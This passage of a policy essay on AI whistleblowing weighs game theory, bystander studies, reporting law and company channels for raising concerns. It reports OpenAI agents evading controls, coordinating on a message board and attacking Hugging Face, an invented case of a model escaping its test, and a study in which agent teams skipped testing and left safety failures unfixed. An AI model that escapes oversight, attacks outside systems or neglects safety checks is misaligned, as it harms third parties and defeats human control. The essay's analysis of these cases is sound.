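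Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Since August 2026 it has asked partners who test its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to first have each model try to escape the test environment, under close human supervision. It also asks them to instruct the model to stop and report if it escapes, so the model at least has someone to tell. But a report helps only if the person who receives it acts, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff already knew that the agents were using a message board.

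## Whether sharing a duty weakens it

Several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public doesn't know whether any of them did less because others also knew something. Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, predicted that when everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act. If Thompson is right, telling everyone to speak up about AI could make a warning less likely.

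Each of Goodin's two lifeguards has a full duty to save the swimmer, but whether each is as likely to dive in as a lifeguard on duty alone is a separate question about how people behave.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models the problem as a simple game. Suppose several people witness the same danger. If at least one of them speaks, each gains b, which measures how much each wants somebody to deal with it. Anyone who speaks also loses c, which represents burdens such as lost time or a risk to her job, and c is smaller than b. A lone witness would therefore always speak, but when there are several, each would prefer to leave it to someone else.

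Suppose also that the witnesses can't confer and that each stays silent with probability q. A witness who speaks gets b − c, while one who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Silence is therefore worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

If speaking were worth more than silence, everyone would speak, and then each would do better by leaving it to the rest. If silence were worth more, nobody would speak, and then each would do better by speaking. The witnesses are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing her behaviour alone, only when the two are worth the same:

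b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the loss from speaking is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2) and when it is a twentieth (c/b = 0.05).

| Witnesses | Each speaks, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody speaks, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody speaks, c/b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | Under 1% |
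| 5 | 33% | 13% | 2% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 5% |

As the group grows, each person becomes much less likely to speak, but there are more people who might. The chance that nobody speaks rises quickly at first and then levels off, never exceeding c/b. Thompson's prediction is too pessimistic for this game, since even with a hundred witnesses somebody speaks four times out of five. But somebody is most likely to speak when there is only one witness and she knows she is alone.

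What a person loses by speaking up affects the risk of total silence more than the number of witnesses does. Halving the group from ten to five lowers that risk only from 17 to 13 per cent. Keeping all ten and cutting the loss from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. A company that wants to hear about dangers should therefore focus more on how it treats people who report them than on how many people share the duty.

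### When the assumptions change

The game assumes that all the witnesses see the same thing, know how many others saw it, would lose as much by speaking, and care equally about the result. The infrastructure engineer in the invented case doesn't know the other four people exist. If she thought she was the only witness, she would speak. But she assumes a security team is watching the same logs, and this belief could keep her quiet even if there were no such team.

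The game also assumes that b is greater than c. An engineer who expects to lose her career for speaking up about a danger to strangers may not care about them enough to meet that condition. She would then stay silent even if she were the only witness, so sharing the duty would not be the reason for her silence.

If the witnesses can talk to one another, they can agree that one of them will speak. This is also an equilibrium, because the chosen person would rather speak than let the danger continue, and the others have no reason to repeat the warning. The agreement ensures that somebody speaks and that only one person bears the personal consequences. Appointing a person in advance has the same effect when the witnesses can't talk. Witnesses who know one another can also report together, which may reduce the harm to each of them, since a company will find it harder to punish ten people than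 one.

If it takes more than one report to convince anybody, witnesses can all stay silent because each expects the others to. A witness with that expectation knows that her own report would fail, so she has no reason to make it. Suppose that at least two of ten witnesses must speak, and that speaking harms each of them a fifth as much as a successful warning benefits her. They may all stay silent indefinitely. They could also settle into a pattern in which each speaks about 27 per cent of the time, but fewer than two would then speak about 21 per cent of the time. The five people in the invented case have a similar problem, because none of their fragments is convincing alone.

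### How bystanders behave

In the classic experiment on this question, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the speakers, actually a recording, mentioned having seizures and later seemed to have one. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

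The students who didn't go for help were still worried about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible when others could also act.

The other listeners were recordings too, so the experiment couldn't measure how often everyone in a real group would have failed to help. But if five real listeners had each had a 31 per cent chance of going for help, independently of one another, at least one would have gone 84 per cent of the time. For two listeners at 62 per cent each, the figure is 86 per cent. On that assumption, the victim would have been about as safe with five listeners as with one, although each of the five would have been much less likely to go for help.

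Later research confirmed that people help less when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when bystanders could physically support each other.

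In an earlier experiment by Fischer, having someone else present reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who had someone with them. When he was large and brutish, 44 per cent of those who were alone helped, compared with 40 per cent of those with company, according to The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine. One explanation is that people recognise a serious emergency more quickly. The engineer's log entries don't look like an emergency, so she may respond more like the people who saw the skinny man.

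In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera recordings of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 per cent.

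This is good evidence against the idea that crowds do nothing, but the researchers counted a calming gesture as help and friends of the people fighting as bystanders. Everyone at a street fight can also see whether anybody has stepped in, while an engineer can't see whether a colleague has already emailed the security team.

### Volunteering in the laboratory

Economists have tested Diekmann's game by paying people to play it. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals were less likely to volunteer in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteers, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

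Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game only once, in groups of three to about a hundred. They volunteered more than the theory predicts, and their willingness didn't fall steadily as the groups got larger. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. This is a reason to be cautious about the advice to lower the cost of speaking up, although laboratory costs are tiny compared with losing a job.

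Large groups may do better than predicted partly because some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one person. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this person would get most of that amount too. Only one volunteer was needed, and the first to come forward paid.

Between 15 and 36 per cent of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, even though waiting might have let someone else pay. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the volunteer received public recognition, and lowest when it cost $4 and was anonymous. If only 15 per cent of people volunteer immediately, a group of ten will include at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred almost always will.

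Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that such eager volunteers can overcome the problem unless a task needs widespread participation. A few of them may therefore be enough to report an escaped AI model, but not enough for Young's model, in which large numbers of people must work together to change an industry. Also, someone who happily gives up $4 may not be willing to give up her career.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to whistleblowing. One player offered the others shares of a pot of money, and only some of them, the insiders, knew its size. When the pot was small, an insider had a financial reason to tell the outsiders, who might otherwise reject a reasonable offer because it looked unfair. When the pot was large, an insider who revealed its size could only be acting for the outsiders' benefit.

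In an earlier version of the paper, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) reported that insiders who stood to gain from whistleblowing didn't leave it to others, but that diffusion of responsibility was severe when their only motive was altruism. This matters for AI because the engineer gains almost nothing by warning the owner of a small website. The finding also fits the evidence on corporate fraud, where employees exposed a much larger share of cases in healthcare, where the law often provides a reward for doing so.

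### Making everyone report child abuse

American child-protection law allows a much larger test of whether sharing a duty weakens it. Every state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, and some states require all other adults to report it too. Comparing these states with the others shows what happens when a duty on everyone is added to a duty on certain professionals.

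In *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) examined reports about 204,414 children in 2013. Fifteen of the 45 jurisdictions had a universal duty to report. These didn't differ significantly from the others in their rates of reports or confirmed abuse.

The universal duty did seem to change who reported. People with no professional duty, such as relatives and neighbours, made 19.5 per cent of reports where everyone had to report and 14 per cent elsewhere. But their reports were less accurate under the universal duty. After allowing for differences between the families, Ho and colleagues estimated that investigators confirmed fewer than 1 in 15 of these reports, compared with 1 in 8 where they reported voluntarily.

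Under a universal duty, mental health staff also made a smaller share of the reports (5.3 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent elsewhere), as did social services staff (7 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent). Ho and colleagues suggest that these professionals may have assumed someone else would report, which would be diffusion of responsibility. But relatives and neighbours may also have reported problems before a family needed professional help. Teachers and healthcare workers made a slightly larger share under a universal duty, so professionals as a whole didn't simply leave reporting to others.

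Delaware had the toughest fines for failing to report child abuse. Its rate of reports was almost four times the national average, but its rate of confirmed abuse was about average. The fines may have led people to make many more reports without helping to find many more abused children.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because states chose their own laws. A state with an unusual amount of abuse or a recent scandal might be more likely to adopt a universal duty. States also have different standards for confirming abuse, and their rates of confirmed abuse vary so widely that a comparison of 45 jurisdictions could easily miss a modest benefit. The study covers only physical abuse, and earlier research had linked universal duties to higher rates of confirmed neglect.

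A later analysis found less harm to accuracy. Using 2019 data on all kinds of maltreatment, Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found no overall relationship between a universal duty to report and the chance that investigators would confirm a report.

Many people may also not know that they have the duty. *A statewide study of the public's knowledge of child abuse reporting laws* (2016) describes a telephone survey of 509 adults in a state where everyone must report suspected abuse. Their understanding of the rules was mixed. If people barely know about a law, we can't learn much from their behavior under it about how they would act if they felt responsible.

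Even so, the child-protection evidence gives little support to a law requiring everyone to report suspicions about AI. Such a law would probably bring in more reports based on weak evidence, which the state would have to investigate. It might also make people more guarded. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that families may be reluctant to seek help if they fear that someone will report them. An engineer might likewise stop mentioning her doubts to colleagues if the law required them to report those doubts.

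### Teams of AI agents

AI agents seem to have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

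In some runs, a single agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders using the same model. For the three models with the largest gaps, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59, 36 and 35 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. Two other models showed gaps of only about 1 and 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, although this doesn't prove that they caused it.

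The researchers then tried to improve the teams. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having the coders review one another's work. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a shared document that set out the safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points.

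A lead helped much less when teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Having a lead alone raised the teams' average safety score by only about 1.5 points, which could have been chance, while having both a lead and a shared document raised it by 8.5 points.

These results only suggest how people might behave. The agents had no jobs to lose and no colleagues to embarrass, so the experiment left out much of what keeps employees quiet. Developers also train agents to follow instructions closely, which may make them more likely than people to ignore problems outside their assigned task. All the agents in a team were copies of one model, whereas a human team may include someone who refuses to ignore a problem. And the agents had to fix a program themselves rather than warn someone else about it.

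The experiment has one advantage over the child-protection data because the researchers could assign the same model to different kinds of team. It shows that telling everyone they are responsible can fail where giving one member the job and the authority to do it succeeds. A company that runs teams of agents can use that finding directly, whether or not it applies to people.

### A named lead alongside a general duty

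Appointing a lead can make everyone else less willing to speak. Suppose, in Diekmann's game, that there are ten witnesses, and that the personal harm from speaking is a fifth of the benefit each gets if anyone speaks. The company then appoints a safety lead who will notice and report the danger half the time. The witnesses know this, so each has less reason to speak. The chance that nobody speaks, including the lead, is about 18 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without a lead. A lead who reports the danger 95 per cent of the time lowers that chance to 5 per cent, but the ten witnesses then have no reason to speak, so if the lead misses the danger, nobody reports it.

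Real people would probably speak up more often, since some of them like to volunteer. The company can also make it easier to tell the lead. If the burden of speaking is only a hundredth of the benefit, the ten witnesses speak often enough to reduce the 5 per cent risk to under 1 per cent.

In that case, though, the witnesses would have done just as well without a lead. The best reason to appoint one is that somebody has to act on the reports. In the invented case, the engineer, the tester and the contractor could each promptly report a small oddity to a different manager, and the company might still not realise that the model had escaped. A lead who received all three reports could put them together and stop the test.

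Everyone can share the duty to raise safety concerns even when one person is named to lead, if the lead has a different task from everyone else. Everyone should pass on what they have seen, even if they think someone else already has. The lead should collect the reports, find out what happened and make sure that someone acts. An engineer who sees signs that a model has escaped, for example, should report them but doesn't have to decide whether it did.

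The child-protection evidence suggests limiting the general duty to people who have specific information to report. It is also a reason to prefer a moral duty or a workplace rule to a law that punishes the public for staying silent.

The general duty can't end when someone tells the lead, because the warnings at Textron and OpenAI both reached people who could have acted on them, yet the warnings apparently changed nothing. If the engineer reports her log entries and hears nothing, she should ask what happened to them, and if the lead has no good answer, she needs someone else to tell.

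## The routes a concern can take

If the safety lead has no good answer, the engineer in the invented case could still go to the company's anonymous line, its board, a public authority, a lawyer, an outside evaluator or a journalist. These routes differ in how much evidence she needs, who learns her name and whether anyone has to reply. California law lets her go to an authority without trying the company first.

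Most people seem to raise concerns with their employer first anyway. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites a 2021 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that three-quarters of recipients of the commission's whistleblower awards had first raised the problem inside their organisation.

### A manager

In an emergency, the engineer's best first route is her manager, who can probably reach the people running the test within minutes. The engineer only needs to show her manager the entries and explain that the machine should have no outside connection. She doesn't need proof.

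The manager will know who raised the concern and may tell others. No law sets a deadline for his reply. When this route fails, it is usually because he decides the problem can wait, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June. A conversation leaves no record, so the person raising the concern should put the warning in writing and say when she will ask about it again.

### The anonymous line

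SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously through an internal process. Employees need only believe in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger covered by the Act or has broken the Act's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

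The engineer probably isn't a covered employee, so the company may not have to let her use the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee who uses the process to report a breach of the law should have legal protection, because the report goes to someone with authority to investigate it, but it leaves open whether companies will give everyone access.

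Anonymity may not last long either. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from looking for the person who made a report. If the engineer describes log entries that only three people have opened, the company could quickly identify her from its access records. Restricting the line to safety staff would make reporters easier to identify, because there would be fewer people to suspect.

If the company did identify her, SB 53 would protect her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported, even though good faith is enough to use the line. A covered employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her for it.

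The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not specify who should run it. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. Ganz and Koch recommend putting the board in charge and keeping the line independent of both the executives and the legal team.

### What the companies promise

Companies can offer whistleblowers more than the law requires. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, published companies' answers to a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI answered most of the questions. The institute published no answers from Meta.

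| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No, but it expected to share more soon | Partly: Google's code of conduct is public, but other policies are internal | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that may break no rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How does it protect anonymous reporters? | Technical measures | Technical measures | Technical measures | It specifies no technical measures |
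| When must the company reply? | No deadlines | No answer | Within 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update and 90 to give an outcome | No deadlines |
| Do contracts restrict disclosure of AI risks? | Only to the public | No | Only to the public | No answer |

Based on these answers, the engineer would be best off at Google DeepMind, where she could take her concern to the board or a regulator if the company missed a deadline. She would be worst off at xAI, because its policy covered only breaches of the law, and a model's escape might not break any law.

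These are the companies' own descriptions, and some are generous. The questionnaire asked whether policies protected people who went to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the fullest option, "broadly protected", but mentioned only government agencies in its added note. Google DeepMind called its policy public because anyone can read Google's code of conduct. AIWI didn't accept that and counted only OpenAI as having published its policy in an undated comparison of the companies. It found that Meta had disclosed that it had a policy but hadn't published it.

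Some of the answers are also out of date. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer with no deadlines of its own must now send monthly updates to covered employees who use the anonymous process. OpenAI published a revised policy the same month. Its Integrity Line, opened in April 2024, takes anonymous reports from any employee at any hour. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, so the security team could handle an engineer's report that it had missed something, which she may not want. Some issues may go to the board's audit committee.

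None of the policies shows what happens to people who use them. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many of the people who made them have since left. Publishing such figures is fairly common elsewhere. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics.

A high number of internal reports may be a good sign, though a company might worry that it would look bad. AIWI also cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, but people may also be more willing to report at well-run companies.

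### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. It says that a large share of them didn't know about or didn't understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap that could make their working lives harder.

One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt "not well-informed" about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal for using the official channels. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. If that is true, an employee could draw attention just by finding out how the anonymous line works.

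This evidence shows that some people have these fears, but not how many. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or what percentage it means by "a large share". It exists to help whistleblowers, so people who distrust their employers may be more likely to talk to it. It also published the findings as part of a campaign to change company policies. The companies could show how common these fears are by surveying their own staff anonymously and publishing the results, which AIWI says none of them has done.

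The fears matter even if they are mistaken, because an engineer who wrongly believes the line is a trap will stay as quiet as one who is right.

### The safety committee or the board

The board can overrule the executives who set the release schedule, which no manager can do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report directly to a board member or committee. The engineer wouldn't have to meet a formal standard of evidence. But directors who don't work at the company every day would probably ask an executive what her log entries meant, and that executive might be the person who had ignored them.

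SB 53 doesn't give an employee a right to a reply from the board. If she uses the anonymous line instead, the directors may take up to three months to see her report. The line is a reasonable way for them to notice that the safety team keeps raising the same concern, but it is far too slow when a model has already escaped its developer's control.

The board committees planned under the White House accord could be a better route, because a committee that received the engineer's report could bypass her managers and ask the company's auditor to check the logs.

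### California's authorities

Two California authorities can receive reports about frontier models. The Attorney General takes reports from employees and runs a whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate agency. The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public through an online portal. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says that developers and the public can both report confidentially.

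When a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects her if she goes to the Attorney General but not if she uses the emergency office's portal. She may report a breach of the law to either. Someone frightened and in a hurry could easily pick the wrong one.

Many witnesses also lack some of the information that a report through the portal should include. Under SB 53, a report should give the date of the incident, a short description, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and why it counts as a critical safety incident. The website owner in the invented case can supply the date and his records, but he can't know whether a model was being used internally, or even that there was a model.

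The law keeps the contents of these reports fairly private. According to CounselStack's copy, the statute exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist can't demand them. The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, or federal or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Act doesn't require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential or to accept anonymous reports.

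Neither authority has a deadline for replying to the engineer. From January 2027, both must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports, which will at least show whether people are using these routes.

An engineer could also give an accurate warning to the correct official and get no result because the official lacks the power to act on it. The emergency office has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority", but no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and the term may not include members of Congress.

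### Why SB 53 missed the first intrusions

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, even though hundreds of AI agents had broken into the company. The state's position follows fairly closely from the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

Three of the four apply only after harm, such as injuries caused by an uncontrolled model, losses from stolen model weights, or a catastrophe. No public account of the attack describes any of these harms.

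The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, fits better because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls and the company had not designed the test to provoke deception. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely disobeyed it, and that they did so in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute both points at length.

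The gap also affects employees. If the reporting rule doesn't cover an incident, a company can keep it from the state without breaking the rule, so employees have no breach of that rule to report.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to tighten the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition, but the invented case might not if the model had only sent the website a great many requests.

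California has not yet amended SB 53. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November included wider incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation once he took office. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concluded that California needed to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

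Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first detailed proposal, a bill called AB 1, on 7 December. Her announcement, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), is more cautious than the state had been, calling it "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold. The bill would settle the question by requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

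AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections and let the emergency office issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it, so an official who receives a warning could act on it. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) adds that the bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The Legislature can't move the bill forward until it returns in January.

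### The European Union's tool and deadlines

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for people who work with AI companies to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can report anonymously and in any official EU language. The tool encrypts the report and gives the sender a secure way to receive updates and answer questions. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

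Until August 2026 it had a serious weakness, because people could use it before the Whistleblower Directive's protections covered reports about the AI Act.

The Directive also sets deadlines, which California's public authorities don't have. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and say within three months what they have done or plan to do. A public authority can take six months if it has a good reason. These rules apply to companies and national authorities, so it is less clear that they bind the AI Office, an EU body.

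Even these deadlines would be slow in an emergency. If someone had reported OpenAI's agents on 5 July, after the company's second alert, an acknowledgement would have been due by 12 July, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. A full answer would have been due in October.

But the deadlines still help, because a person who has heard nothing after three months knows that the route has failed and can try another. Ganz and Koch say that without a deadline, people tend to believe nobody will act on a report, and they call this belief the main deterrent to whistleblowing. In California, the engineer could wait indefinitely for the Attorney General without knowing whether anyone had opened her message.

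Companies have their own duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but its limits are uncertain too. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported its models' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and wants officials to interpret the duty in light of its purpose. Until they do, an employee can't assume that the AI Office knows about an incident just because her company does.

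### A lawyer or an independent adviser

Before the engineer uses one of these routes, a lawyer can tell her which of them protects her, and has a professional duty to keep what she says confidential. She has to choose her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers work for the company. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers with relevant experience, some of whom take cases for free, and offers grants towards whistleblowers' defence.

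She can sometimes show the lawyer the log file too. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Like much whistleblower law, it helps her less if the dangerous conduct is legal.

A lawyer may not be able to tell her whether the log entries are alarming. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for such questions. An insider uses a secure platform to ask independent experts questions anonymously, and she and AIWI choose the experts together. She has to word her questions so that they reveal nothing confidential.

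The engineer could ask, for example, what might innocently explain outside traffic from an isolated machine, and how to rule out each explanation. She wouldn't have to name the company or the model, or share any logs. An expert might suggest looking for an exception left open for software updates, which would lead her to the contractor. Having asked someone qualified might also help if she later had to show that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

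The secrecy limits the answer, since an expert who hasn't seen the logs can only say what such entries usually mean. Advice like this would have been a poor way to settle the dispute over Boisjoly's O-rings, which depended on the details of the data. The expert also can't stop the model or question the company. Asking for advice isn't reporting to one of the people or authorities SB 53 lists, so the engineer shouldn't assume that the law protects it. Third Opinion seems most useful when a worry can wait a few days and she is still deciding whether she has a concern at all.

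### A third-party evaluator

An evaluator such as METR can understand the logs and may already have access to the company's systems. The engineer doesn't need formal proof, because investigating is the evaluator's job. If the company has agreed to tiered escalation, the evaluator can take her concern to people further from the managers who ignored it.

An outside evaluator owes its legal duties mainly to the company that gave it access. It has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, has no deadline for replying to an employee who raises a concern, and may not be able to tell her what it found. She has her own confidentiality agreement, so she needs to know what the company allows her to say.

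Company policies can leave unclear which outside parties staff may contact. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could submit reports to an "external/independent third party". That phrase might include an evaluator, or it might mean only a firm the company pays to run its hotline. After the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, an employee could reasonably want an example of a permitted third party before contacting one.

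AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. If it passes, raising a concern with one of them could become more like reporting it to a public authority, though legal protection for the conversation would depend on the bill's final wording.

### The press

A journalist can publish what a company or an authority has ignored, and the Attorney General may take more interest in a problem once newspapers report it. Journalists set their own standard of proof and will usually want documents or a second source, but the engineer has only one log file, which she may not be allowed to share. California law strongly protects reporters from having to name their sources in court, but it does not stop the company from working out who opened the file.

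SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not clearly protect her if she warns the website owner directly, although he is the person who most needs to know.

In the European Union she might have protection. Under the Directive, a person may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action by the deadline. She may go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. These provisions apply only to breaches of the rules the Directive covers.

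Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing goes unaddressed for a long time. They still don't recommend this protection for American law, because it is "unprecedented in the US". Their position is surprising because Koch's organisation, AIWI, had earlier criticised the whistleblower protections under discussion in California for falling short of international standards, and pointed out that those standards already apply to most AI companies in other countries.

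There is precedent for taking a safety concern to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' missions on long flights despite a hijacking alert. The government fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a regulation against disclosing such information did not remove his protection under the federal employees' whistleblower law.

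The guide is much more accurate about private companies. Two Boeing auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the main law protecting corporate whistleblowers covers reports to the government, Congress and supervisors, but not to the media.

Ganz and Koch's reason seems to be mostly about what American lawmakers will accept. A bill that protected leaks to newspapers might get fewer votes than one that protected reports to the Attorney General, and the narrower bill would still help a lot of people. That is a sensible reason to draft a narrower bill, but it doesn't mean an engineer who goes public deserves to be fired.

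The risks of false alarms and of helping attackers are better arguments against the protection. But an official can receive the engineer's log file in confidence and question the company before the public is alarmed.

These arguments assume that the official will do something. They are much weaker when the authority has no power over the danger, as may be true in California now, or has the power and doesn't answer. A narrow protection seems justified for those cases. It would cover an employee who had good grounds to fear serious harm, had first told an authority if there was time, and revealed only what people needed to protect themselves. The engineer could then say that a model had escaped and which site it had attacked, without publishing the layout of the network.

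California would first have to set a deadline for its authorities. Without one, nobody could tell when an official had taken too long, and an employee would have to guess whether the law allowed her to speak yet.

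## What speaking up costs and what it changes

An engineer who correctly guesses that the law protects her may still lose her job and wait years for a court to rule in her favor. A duty to speak is hard to defend if it ruins the people who fulfill it, or if they suffer for warnings that change nothing.

### What a person can lose

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which employees earn in instalments over several years. An employee who loses her job usually loses the instalments she hasn't yet earned. These can be worth far more than her salary when the company is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in 2026.

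A foreign engineer who loses her job for speaking up may also have to leave the country. Workers on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled professionals, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or go home. A retaliation claim takes much longer, so she could win her case after she had already left.

She would need a lawyer too, and in American courts each side normally pays its own, even if it wins. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins. Senator Grassley's federal bill would also cover legal fees and add double back pay. But that money comes at the end of a case, and until then she depends on her savings or on a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

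For an employee who speaks up, damage to her reputation may be the hardest loss to repair. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently opposed the launch of a risky product and warned about dangers to children. The company denied any connection and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If she is telling the truth, she has lost her job and must also explain a false accusation to future employers. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no dismissed employee can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this is a warning to everyone still at the company.

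### How common retaliation is

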